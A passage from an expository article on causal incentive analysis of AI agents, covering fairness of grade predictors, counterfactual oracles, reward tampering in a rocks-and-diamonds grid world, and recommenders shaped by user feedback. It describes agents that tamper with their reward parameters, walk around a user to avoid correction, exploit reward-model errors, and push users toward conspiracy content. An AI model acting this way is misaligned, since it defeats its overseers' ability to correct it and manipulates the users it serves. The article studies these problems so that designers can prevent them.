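Suppose there are two equally common races and two schools. School A takes 75% of the students of one race and 25% of the other, and its students average 6 points more than those at school B. Observing the school reduces the predictor's expected squared error by 3² = 9, so hiding it makes predictions less accurate. The average gap between the races is 3 points, so observing race reduces the error by 1.5² = 2.25 when the predictor can't see the school, but by nothing when it can.

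Information links therefore work differently from other arrows. An arrow into a decision means that the agent actually receives the information. Because that information can block a path, adding an information link can remove an incentive.

Leaving out the link from race is safe only if no other input reveals race. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can gain access to such information through unanticipated correlations with its inputs. In the 2019 paper, they compare such access to a poker player sneaking a look at an opponent's cards. A mistake of this kind would matter where an unobserved variable has positive value of information. Value of control can similarly point to a missing arrow out of the decision. For example, the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, so an agent might reach parts of the program its designers thought were out of bounds.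 Claims that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward also depend on arrows being absent.

Carey and colleagues discuss a stricter standard, under which an objective encourages unfairness only if a sensitive attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. In their example, an insurer predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race affects address, and address affects the number of recorded accidents. Race has a response incentive but no value of information, so the insurer's objective does not encourage unfairness by this standard. If the police recorded accidents more often for drivers of one race than for other drivers at the same address, the graph would need an arrow from race to recorded accidents, and the objective would then encourage unfairness.

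### Hidden common causes

A SCIM also requires the random inputs of different variables to be independent. This assumption fails if two variables in the graph have a hidden common cause, meaning a variable outside the graph that affects both. For example, family wealth might affect which high school a student attends and, through private tutoring, the student's grade. If the modeller leaves wealth out, the random inputs to high school and grade are correlated.

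The verdict on race can then be wrong even if race affects only the choice of school. Suppose that students of one race always attend the better-funded school, while students of the other attend it only if their families are wealthy. The races are equally common, half the families of each are wealthy, and wealth adds 6 points to a grade. At the better-funded school, half the students of the first race and all the students of the second come from wealthy families, so students of the second race average 3 points more. If a predictor already sees the school, also seeing race would reduce its mean squared error by 1.5 squared points.

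This happens because the school is a collider between race and wealth. If the graph includes wealth as an unobserved variable, observing the school opens the path race → high school ← family wealth → grade, and the test correctly shows that race can have value of information. Adding wealth to the graph would change the predictor from passing to failing by the stricter standard that Carey and colleagues discuss.

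A modeller can restore independence by adding the common cause to the graph, but must first recognise that it exists, and the data may not reveal it. Richardson and Robins (2023) object in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* that the assumption of independent errors is untestable and brings in a vast number of further assumptions that are unnecessary for most purposes.

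One response is to calculate how wrong a verdict could be. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) presents methods for estimating the worst-case change in counterfactual fairness for a given amount of unmeasured confounding. Even when confounding was high, predictors trained to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than standard predictors, including those that only left out the protected attribute.

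### What a missing arrow denies

Researchers disagree about what an arrow means. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin, where the chance of winning is one half whether the player bets on heads or tails. In an ordinary influence diagram a missing arrow stands for probabilistic independence, so a modeller who omits the coin as a variable can leave out the arrow from the bet to winning. But whichever way the coin lands, the opposite bet would have changed the result, so Heckerman and Shachter count the bet as a cause of the result.

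The statistician Philip Dawid's *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) instead says that one variable affects another if the second's probability distribution depends on the value an outside intervention gives the first. By this definition, the bet has no effect on winning. The difference matters for incentive analysis because seeing the coin before betting would guarantee a win, as in Carey's coin game. A modeller who added the coin but still left out the arrow from the bet to winning would conclude that seeing the coin was worthless.

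Heckerman and Shachter also hold that a claim about the effects of a variable such as a person's sex is incomplete until it names a decision that would change that variable. Someone might believe that changing an embryo's chromosomes at conception would affect the later risk of breast cancer but that a sex-change operation at birth would not. For this person, sex causes breast cancer with respect to the first decision only.

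Their formal definition starts from unresponsiveness. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would take the same value whatever the decision. A set of variables causes an outcome, with respect to a decision, if the decision cannot change the outcome without changing at least one variable in the set, and if removing any variable from the set would make this false.

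The arrow from gender to grade is ambiguous in the same way. Changing the gender recorded on an application would not affect a student's later grades, but being raised as a different gender might. The modeller needs to specify which change they mean before anyone can judge counterfactual fairness.

Heckerman and Shachter define causes relative to decisions, so they require causal structure only downstream of decisions. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010), a patient's genotype has no cause with respect to the choice of treatment, because the treatment can't change it. If gene therapy becomes an option, genotype responds to a decision, and the modeller has to work out its causal role. Limiting causal structure in this way is an advantage for someone choosing a treatment, because they don't have to explain every statistical dependency.

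### Incentives that need fully causal arrows

An analysis of value of information does not need causal arrows, because it depends only on what can be inferred about one variable from another. The other three incentive concepts require every arrow in the graph to be causal. Everitt and colleagues show this with pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives.

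The same thing can happen in the grade predictor if a modeller reverses the arrow between race and high school, so that the school appears to cause race. Neither variable responds to the prediction, so the new diagram still meets Heckerman and Shachter's requirement. It can also represent the same probabilities, and the conclusions about value of information do not change. But there is no longer a directed path from race to the prediction or to accuracy, so race loses its response incentive and its value of control. Dawid compares the arrows in a purely probabilistic graph to construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the building.

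Instrumental control incentives can disappear in a similar way. In the fitness-tracker model, calorie intake completely determines body weight, which affects fitness. A modeller could replace the arrow from body weight to fitness with one from calorie intake to fitness. The results would be the same for every policy, and the diagram would still be causal in the weaker sense. But body weight would no longer lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so under the test there would be no incentive to control it. An experimenter could not tell which diagram was right from data on the system's recommendations and their results, and would have to change body weight by some other means.

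### Determinism and Dawid's objection

A response incentive concerns what an agent would have done if something had been different. Ronald Howard developed a canonical form for influence diagrams to answer such counterfactual questions, and Heckerman and Shachter generalised it. In this form, every variable that responds to a decision must be a deterministic function of its parents, so the modeller moves the uncertainty into extra variables that the decision cannot affect.

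Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment and the patient may or may not take it. An extra variable records whether the patient is the type who follows the recommendation, does the opposite, always takes the treatment, or never takes it. The type and the recommendation together determine whether the patient takes the treatment. In structural causal influence models (SCIMs), Carey and colleagues extend this determinism to every variable except the decision, because a response incentive can concern a variable upstream of the decision.

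The difficulty is that different deterministic models can fit the same probabilities. The forum post *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* illustrates this with two yes-or-no variables that agree 75% of the time. Race and school fit the pattern in the earlier example, where 75% of one race attend school A and 75% of the other attend school B. Here are two possible populations:

| How race affects the choice of school | Population 1 | Population 2 |
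|---|---|---|
| Attends the school typical of their race | 75% | 50% |
| Attends the school typical of the other race | 25% | 0% |
| Attends school A whatever their race | 0% | 25% |
| Attends school B whatever their race | 0% | 25% |

Both populations produce the same attendance figures, but every student in the first would have attended the other school had their race been different, compared with only half in the second. A predictor that relies on the school has a response incentive on race in both models, but in the first it would have treated twice as many students differently had their race been different. Nobody can observe the same student growing up as a member of each race, so even a perfect experiment on race and school could not distinguish the two models.

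Everitt and colleagues report that Dawid objected to the deterministic requirement in 2002, arguing that it forces modellers to make arbitrary choices about relationships they may know nothing about, and that those choices can change the answer to a counterfactual question. In the example, the choice affects the extent of unfairness but not whether an incentive is present.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, accepts Dawid's criticism but rejects the further claim that causal inference doesn't need an account of counterfactuals. Beckers develops such an account for models with probabilistic relationships. Applying it to response incentives might let modellers avoid inventing deterministic functions, but the existing tests and proofs use SCIMs.

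### Arrows that exist only in some outcomes

A fixed graph has the same arrows however events turn out. This causes trouble for the counterfactual oracle, Stuart Armstrong's design for a question-answering system that should not try to make its own predictions come true. After someone submits a question, a coin decides what happens to the answer:

```
heads (read mode):    answer → world state     reward fixed at 0
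tails (reward mode):  answer → reward ← world state
```

In read mode people see the answer and may act on it, but the system's reward is always 0. In reward mode nobody sees the answer, and the system receives 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. Neither graph has a path from the answer through the world state to the reward, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the world state.

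A single graph for the whole procedure has to include every arrow that exists in either mode. It therefore contains the path answer → world state → reward, so the test shows a possible incentive that the design prevents.

Suppose a system is asked whether a company will go bankrupt. The chance of bankruptcy is 30% if people read no prediction or a prediction of survival, but 80% if they read a prediction of bankruptcy. If the system always publishes its answer and is always rewarded for accuracy, its expected reward is 0.6 for predicting bankruptcy and 0.4 for predicting survival, so it predicts bankruptcy and helps to cause it. For a counterfactual oracle that enters reward mode 10% of the time, the expected reward is −0.04 for predicting bankruptcy and 0.04 for predicting survival, so it predicts survival. This result depends on the missing arrow in reward mode, because if the answer leaked,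 the system could again gain by influencing the company's fate.

A decision tree handles this case more directly because it can show an influence that exists in one outcome and not in another. The tree starts with the system's answer, then splits on the coin, then on whether the company goes bankrupt. The modeller enters separate probabilities on each branch. After tails, the chance of bankruptcy is 30% whatever the answer was, while after heads it depends on the answer.

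Trees grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no events in sequence can produce 1,024 endpoints. Everitt and colleagues describe trees as more flexible but less compact than influence diagrams, and leave a tree-based theory of incentives to future work.

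## Stating what the agent optimises over time

The incentive tests assume that an agent makes one decision and has one fixed objective. An agent that acts over many steps still fits this scheme if the modeller treats its whole policy as a single decision. That stops working when the agent's actions can alter the program that computes its reward, because the objective may then change between steps. The modeller then has to state whether the agent judges a later outcome by the reward function that will be running by then, the one running now, or the one the designers meant to write.

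*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) compares these possibilities in a small grid world. The paper studies reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that computes its reward, and distinguishes it from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in that process without changing it.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function that can change

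The agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds there and no rocks.

```
.           agent   wall      goal   goal
.           user    .         .      .
.           .       diamond   rock   .
Θ_rock      .       .         .      rock
Θ_diamond   .       .         .      .
```

The two tiles at the lower left hold the reward parameters Θ_rock and Θ_diamond, each of which is either 1 or −1. The reward at step *t* is

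*R*ₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

At the start, Θ_rock is 1 and Θ_diamond is −1, so the agent gets positive reward for rocks and negative reward for diamonds. When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. When it steps on the user's tile, Θ_rock becomes −1 and Θ_diamond becomes 1, as the user intends. The designers intend the agent to stay off the parameter tiles and not to walk around the user.

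The table shows the best the agent can do with each parameter setting, assuming that the goal area has room for all three objects and ignoring the time spent moving them. The last column gives the score by the user's own standard, diamonds minus rocks.

| Θ_rock, Θ_diamond | Best contents of the goal area | Reward received per step | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (at the start) | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
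| −1, 1 (after visiting the user) | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 (after tampering) | all three objects | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learner maximises its total reward, the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state of the grid apart from the parameters and Θₜ is the pair of parameters at the same step. The learner could get 2 per step by gathering the rocks, but one visit to the Θ_diamond tile makes both parameters 1, and it can then get 3 per step by gathering everything. In a long enough episode, the extra reward exceeds the reward lost during the detour.

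The diagram contains two kinds of path from the agent's first action, *A*₁, to the rewards. The path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂ represents moving objects around, the way the designers want the agent to earn reward. The path *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂ represents tampering. The graph therefore allows for an incentive to tamper, though Everitt and Hutter note that an agent whose original reward function gave the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by changing it.

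### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite all of their own code. In his solution, the agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them with the reward function it has when it chooses. At step *k*, the agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) over later steps *t*. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation. This method removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards used to choose the first action, because those rewards now depend on Θ₁, which is fixed before the agent acts.

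The agent's aims can still change between steps. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then start removing them. This is called time inconsistency, and economists have long studied it in people. Benthall and Lujan trace this research to Robert Strotz, who showed that people whose discount rates vary over time make plans they later want to abandon, even if they learn nothing new.

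A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes its own later changes of aim into account. It predicts that each later action will serve whatever reward function it has by then, but scores the results with the reward function it has now. At the start, when Θ_rock is 1 and Θ_diamond is −1, it compares three plans:

- If it leaves the parameters alone, it will go on to gather two rocks, worth 2 per step.
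- If it passes the user, it will go on to gather the diamond, worth −1 per step.
- If it sets both parameters to 1, it will go on to gather all three objects, worth 2 − 1 = 1 per step.

The agent therefore walks around the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers the rocks. It never rewrites its reward function, but it prevents the user from correcting a faulty one.

The path responsible is *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *A*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₃. The first action affects the parameters Θ₂, which determine the objective of the second action, but the agent scores the result by Θ₁. Because the two actions maximise different quantities, the diagram has to treat them as decisions of two different agents. Steve Omohundro gave this sort of reason in 2008 for expecting AI systems to try to preserve their objectives. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this claim, that an agent never changes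 its utility function if it modifies itself only when its current utility function rates the change as a strict improvement.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions would serve its present reward function. At the start, it expects to gather two rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid the correction. The shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile, and walking around would take two extra steps. The agent takes the shorter route, the user's correction changes its reward parameters, and from then on it gathers the diamond as intended. In its diagram, *A*₁ and *A*₂ belong to the same agent and *A*₂ does not depend on Θ₂, so there is no path from Θ₂ to any reward.

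The good result depends partly on where the user is. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would gather the rocks and never receive the correction, because it is indifferent to correction and does not seek it.

"Ignoring" describes how the agent scores its plans and does not imply that the agent is ignorant. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes this point about earlier versions of the same designs, which it calls hedonistic (the standard learner), realistic (TI-considering) and ignorant (TI-ignoring). An agent could correctly predict its own modification and still choose actions by the "ignorant" formula.

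Everitt and Hutter say that the choice between the two variants depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Neither variant prepares for a new objective. For example, a TI-ignoring agent that currently values diamonds would start a diamond-making process that nobody could stop, even if the user were about to remove diamonds from the reward function.

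### Learning what the user intended

A direct learner treats the intended reward function, Θ_user, as an unknown fact and maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ_user). Anything the user provides, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections, is data about Θ_user. No action can change Θ_user, so the agent cannot tamper with it.

Suppose a direct learner in the grid assigns equal probability to the user wanting only rocks and wanting only diamonds, and that visiting the user would reveal which. If it doesn't visit, each object it delivers is as likely to give a reward of −1 as 1, so its expected reward is 0. If it visits first, it can get a reward of 2 per step if the user wants rocks and 1 if the user wants diamonds, for an average of 1.5. It therefore goes to the user first and then gathers the diamond.

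With *D*₂ standing for the data the agent receives after its first action, the path behind this visit looks almost the same as the one that leads a TI-considering agent to avoid the user:

```
TI-considering:   A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3
                  A2 serves Θ2, but Θ1 determines R3

direct learning:  A1 → D2 → A2 → S3 → R3
                  A2 serves Θ_user, and Θ_user determines R3
```

A TI-considering agent can gain by controlling which objective its later action serves. A direct learner's later action already serves the right objective, so influencing the data helps only by making that action better informed. Everitt and Hutter apply this as a general rule: if every path from a variable to an agent's rewards passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to get better information. A modeller has to record which objective each decision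 serves, because the arrows alone do not distinguish the two kinds of agent.

An incentive to obtain information can also be harmful. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

### When the learner misreads its evidence

Direct learning depends heavily on the likelihood, which is the probability the agent assigns to each piece of data under each possible value of Θ_user. The agent never observes Θ_user or the true rewards, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it.

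Everitt and Hutter give a simplified example without the grid. An agent can ask an expert, who tells the truth about what the user wants, or a fool, who always says "rock". The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already said so. Collecting a rock always succeeds, while collecting a diamond succeeds 25% of the time. A successful collection gives a reward of 1 if it matches the latest answer. With two actions left, a standard learner's expected reward is 0.5 if it tries for a diamond twice, but 1 if it asks the fool and then collects a rock. A direct learner with the correct likelihood gains nothing by asking the fool, because it treats the fool's answer as uninformative.

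The result changes if the designer wrongly assumes that the fool is right 90% of the time. An agent that has not spoken to the expert might start by thinking rocks and diamonds equally likely. If the fool says "rocks", the agent then puts the probability that the user wants rocks at 90%. If the fool says "rocks" again and the agent treats this as independent evidence, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. With the correct likelihood, it would stay at 50% however often the agent asked.

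An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect to move them in a convenient direction. For any policy π,

E[P(Θ_user | data) | π] = P(Θ_user).

The agent's average belief after seeing the data equals its belief beforehand only if it uses the same likelihood to predict the data and to interpret them. Suppose the agent had learned that the fool always says "rock" but still interpreted the answer as 90% reliable. It could then foresee that asking the fool would make it more confident that rocks are rewarded. Since rocks are easier to collect, this would raise its expected reward over a long episode and give it an incentive to corrupt its own evidence.

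Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose deriving the likelihood from the assumption that users tend to choose actions that serve their goals. Everitt and Hutter object that this likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with. They suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that it would not resist a user who wanted to replace a faulty one.

With a counterfactual reward function, the designer doesn't need to specify this likelihood. The agent optimises the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the user would have set them to reward diamonds under this policy, so it gathers the diamond.

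The diagram for this design contains two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The agent's real actions cannot affect the second copy, so its only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn about the hypothetical one. The design requires that the agent can learn how the reward function is produced, and that the same causal mechanisms operate in both copies. It also depends on the choice of safe policy. If that policy kept the agent standing still at the start, the user would never correct the parameters, and the agent would gather rocks.

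### Three missing arrows

The conclusions about the two current-reward-function agents depend on arrows that Everitt and Hutter leave out of the diagrams. They state these omissions as assumptions:

| Assumption | Missing arrow | What the agent might do if the arrow existed |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private: it affects the world only through the agent's actions | Θ₂ → *S*₃ | Change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate |
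| The reward function is based on states only: it does not score the parameters themselves | Θ₂ → *R*₂, where *R*₂ is the reward as judged by Θ₁ | Set the parameters to whatever values its present reward function favours |
| The reward function is uninformative about the environment | unknown feature of the environment → Θ₂ | Change its reward function to learn from the user's reaction |

Privacy would fail, for instance, if trading partners could inspect the agent's reward function and dealt only with agents that valued honesty. Even a TI-ignoring agent might then change its reward function, because the change would affect the world directly.

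To see how the second assumption matters, suppose the initial reward function also gives a bonus of 2 per step whenever both parameters are 1. A TI-ignoring agent expects to gather the two rocks either way, so it values tampering at 2 + 2 = 4 per step and leaving the parameters alone at 2. A TI-considering agent foresees that after tampering it would also gather the diamond, so it values tampering at 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, which is still more than 2. Both agents now tamper, although each judges the future by its current reward function.

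The third assumption matters only for the TI-considering agent. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would not see its future reward functions, so it cannot expect to learn from them.

Everitt and Hutter accept that these assumptions often hold only partly, and recommend judging case by case how far they fail and with what consequences. Direct learning needs three similar assumptions about the user's data: the data affect the world only through the agent's actions, the intended reward does not depend on the data, and the data carry no information about how the environment works.

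### Giving a system the right diagram

The diagrams in this section describe different systems, unlike the two in the earlier actor-critic example, which both correctly described one system at different levels of detail. Drawing a standard learner as a TI-ignoring agent does not make it indifferent to its reward parameters. The modelling error is to analyse a real system with the diagram of a design it does not implement.

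To avoid this error, the modeller has to check which reward function scores a future state, the one at that time (Θₜ) or the one at the moment of choice (Θₖ), and how the agent predicts its own later actions. The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents use the same scoring formula but predict their later actions differently, so the modeller can't tell them apart from the reward code alone. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the choice of learning algorithm may determine which type an agent is, with some versions of the SARSA algorithm being naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring.

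A system also needs a way to apply its current reward function to states it has not reached. A learner that only receives a number after each action cannot do this. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argue in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that most reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper. On a similar grid, a standard learner tampered during training, but their current-reward-function agent did not. They built that agent by training one predictor for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds. The current reward parameters determined which of the two numbers the agent maximised.

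Everitt and Hutter warn that programmers trying to write a direct learner may build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake. They may be tempted to estimate the intended reward function from the data so far and use that estimate to score every future plan. In the earlier example, with rocks and diamonds equally likely, this program would value every plan at 0, including a visit to the user, because its scores leave out anything it would learn along the way. A direct learner has to work out what it would learn under each plan and score the plan accordingly.

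### Which part of the environment is the reward function?

Everitt and Hutter note that nobody can identify tampering from a standard Markov decision process. In such a model, a fixed function assigns a reward to each state. The state includes everything relevant, so it contains the parameter tiles as well as the rocks and the diamond. If the modeller merges *S*₂ and Θ₂ into one node, the legitimate path and the tampering path both become *A*₁ → state → *R*₂. Pushing a rock and stepping on a parameter tile are then two ways of reaching a state with a higher reward.

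The difference comes from interpreting two of the tiles as the agent's reward function and stating how the designers intended it to change. In a puzzle game where the same tiles were levers the player was supposed to use, the states, actions and rewards could be identical, but setting both parameters to 1 would be good play. An analyst could not tell which description was right even from a complete record of the agent's behaviour and rewards.

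The boundary between a reward function and its input raises the same difficulty. Everitt and Hutter treat input tampering as a separate problem. Their example is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. Judging the future by the current reward function does not solve this problem, because the function is unchanged but receives false information. They suggest that the reward could instead depend on the agent's beliefs about the state, provided the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

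*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends partly on their internal needs. When Metoyer gave the agents a free action that reset those needs, their learning of the task collapsed. Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering, but a modeller who counted the needs as part of the reward function would call it tampering with the function.

A similar problem arises when a person's preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this influence at −100, but once it has worked he rates further conspiracy content at 100 per step. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, its optimal policy over three steps is to influence him throughout, for a total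 of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks implicitly have this objective.

Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would stop the system from converting him, but it would also lock in those preferences. Unlike a current-reward-function agent, the system would never switch to a later standard. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measured his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracies.

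Carroll and colleagues also show that a different story about the same states, actions and rewards can make the influence seem desirable, so the formal model may not determine which preferences should count. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that a system optimising it should do nothing in many settings.

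## Saying whether parts of the system adapt to one another

The incentive tests hold fixed everything except the agent's policy. If a modeller draws a click predictor as an ordinary variable, its mechanism (the rule by which it depends on its parents) stays the same even if other parts of the system change. Many real systems don't work like this, because developers retrain one part on data that another part helped to produce. The same diagram can therefore describe two systems that behave differently.

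### A recommender with a model of its user

Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get them. Here are the original design and a proposed repair:

```
Rewarded for actual clicks
    original opinions → model of opinions
    original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
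    posts → influenced opinions
    posts → clicks
    information link: model of opinions → posts

Rewarded for predicted clicks
    original opinions → model of opinions → predicted clicks
    original opinions → influenced opinions
    posts → influenced opinions
    posts → predicted clicks
    information link: model of opinions → posts
```

The first graph contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions. For example, the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

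In the second graph, the utility is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility, so the incentive to influence them disappears. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and therefore to choose posts that the user would like.

Everitt and colleagues add the condition in the text that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post on its own. The graph does not show whether the developers did this.

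### Two click models, one graph

Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train click models on past user data. If people started reacting differently to the posts they see, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the best policy. A mechanised graph, which has a node for each variable's mechanism, shows this dependence:

```
how opinions respond to posts → how clicks are predicted → recommendation policy
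```

Suppose a system shows each user two posts in a row, either both calm or both heated. In the invented figures below, a heated post gets fewer clicks at first, but it changes users so that they click more on the next one. The last row shows what would happen if a heated post made users click less on the next one instead.

| Posts | Clicks on first post | Clicks on second post | Score from a model trained on isolated posts | Score from a model trained on whole sessions |
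|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Heated | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Heated, if users react differently | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

With the isolated-post model, the system always chooses calm posts. With the whole-session model, it chooses heated posts, which score 1.25 against 1.00 for calm posts. If the second figure drops to 0.40 and the developers retrain the model, the system switches to calm posts. The switch happens at 0.55, where the two scores are equal. Only the policy of the system with the whole-session model therefore depends on how heated posts change people, yet the repaired graph fits both systems.

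Scoring posts one at a time would not by itself avoid the problem. If the developers used ordinary logs, in which half the views of heated posts came from users who had just seen another heated post, the average click rate for heated posts would be (0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.625, against 0.50 for calm ones. The system would again choose heated posts.

The graphical test's result is mathematically correct here. Once the click model is fixed, a user's actual opinions don't affect the system's score, so by the formal definition there is no instrumental control incentive on them. But the system behaves just like one that changes opinions to get clicks, and after retraining it would respond to the same changes in its users. Kenton and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as the mark of goal-directed influence, and it is also what the designers wanted to prevent.

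### When to trust the graph

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when every arrow from one mechanism to another points into a decision rule. Arrows into decision rules are allowed because the analysis already assumes that the agent adapts its policy to everything else. The recommender breaks this condition because it has an arrow into the rule for predicting clicks, which is not a decision rule.

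An ordinary causal influence diagram cannot represent such an arrow. Kenton and colleagues give procedures for translating between ordinary and mechanised graphs, but translating into an ordinary graph discards arrows into mechanisms that are not decision rules, and translating back does not restore them. Some mechanised graphs have the same limitation. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) defines mechanised influence diagrams so that arrows between mechanisms can only enter decision rules, which means a modeller using that definition could not draw the problematic arrow either.

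The condition can fail even when no harmful incentive exists. If heated posts left users unchanged and each got 0.45 clicks, a session-trained model would score them at 0.90 and the system would prefer calm posts. The click model would still depend on users' reactions, so the modeller would have to examine that dependence before drawing a conclusion.

Kenton and colleagues say the condition is often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. But they also say this assumption is likely to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. A recommender that learns from its own users can produce both kinds of data.

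### Products that learn from their own users

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes two feedback loops. In one, a model retrains on data about items it selected, and users give no feedback on the items it left out. In the other, users change their preferences in response to recommendations. The first loop is enough to break the condition, because the click model then depends on the recommendation policy. An incentive to change users arises only if the second loop is also present and the changes in preferences affect the reward.

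The first loop can have large effects. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. Individual customers bought a broader range of items, but with most of the recommenders tested, total demand became concentrated on fewer items. An analyst who treated the recommender's training data as fixed would miss both effects.

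Chatbot developers now use similar methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would receive a "love" reaction (a heart emoji), and used the prediction as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test, the version that gave this reward the most weight received 28% more love reactions than the baseline. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one.

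The reward from this predictor depended on users' later behaviour through the developers' choice of signal, which a diagram of the training run alone would leave out. The predictor scores one reply at a time, given up to ten turns of conversation, so it may look like the isolated-post model, but Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because they were associated with later use of the chatbot. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of love reactions on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. If the association had been negative, the developers would have had a reason to choose another signal.

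The same thing happens on a larger scale in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats. Eight of these versions were deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Each round of reinforcement learning optimises only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so a diagram of that step would contain no path through the user's later opinions or habits.

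However, the developers also tested new versions and training methods on live users for seven days, measuring how widely people used the product and how much they engaged with it. A version that made people more eager to return would do better on these measures, whether because it was better company or because it had changed what they wanted. Like the whole-session model, selecting versions by their results over a week can therefore reward influence that the training step ignores.

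The reward models in this project also had to keep changing. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It predicted annotators' preferences in live chats with 61% accuracy on that month's batch, but only 50% to 51% on the next three batches, about as good as guessing. Each time they retrained it with a new batch, its accuracy on that batch was between 63% and 67%. In another test, they trained one copy of a model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with earlier versions. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the first copy.

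These results show that the best reward model and training data depend on the current chatbot. They leave unclear whether the chatbot changed anyone's preferences, because trained annotators supplied most of the labels, and the product and the replies being compared were also changing.

The twelfth version failed in a different way. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model scored this version's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and set a limit of 65% on this preference rate for later versions. Besides influencing its users, a system trained on predicted approval can therefore fail to please them, and the developers' response changes how the next version is trained.

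The condition is hard to meet when developers keep retraining a product on data from its own users. It is easier to meet if the designers write the reward formula by hand, or train a predictor once on data from people who have never used the system.

### Rewarding only some effects of an action

Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a stricter way of predicting clicks, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe in detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer first picks out a part of the environment, called the delicate state, that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. The agent then gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate state.

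The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action or policy, such as one the designers trust.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would develop under that default.
3. Score each action the agent might take as if the delicate state developed in that way, while letting the action affect everything else as usual.

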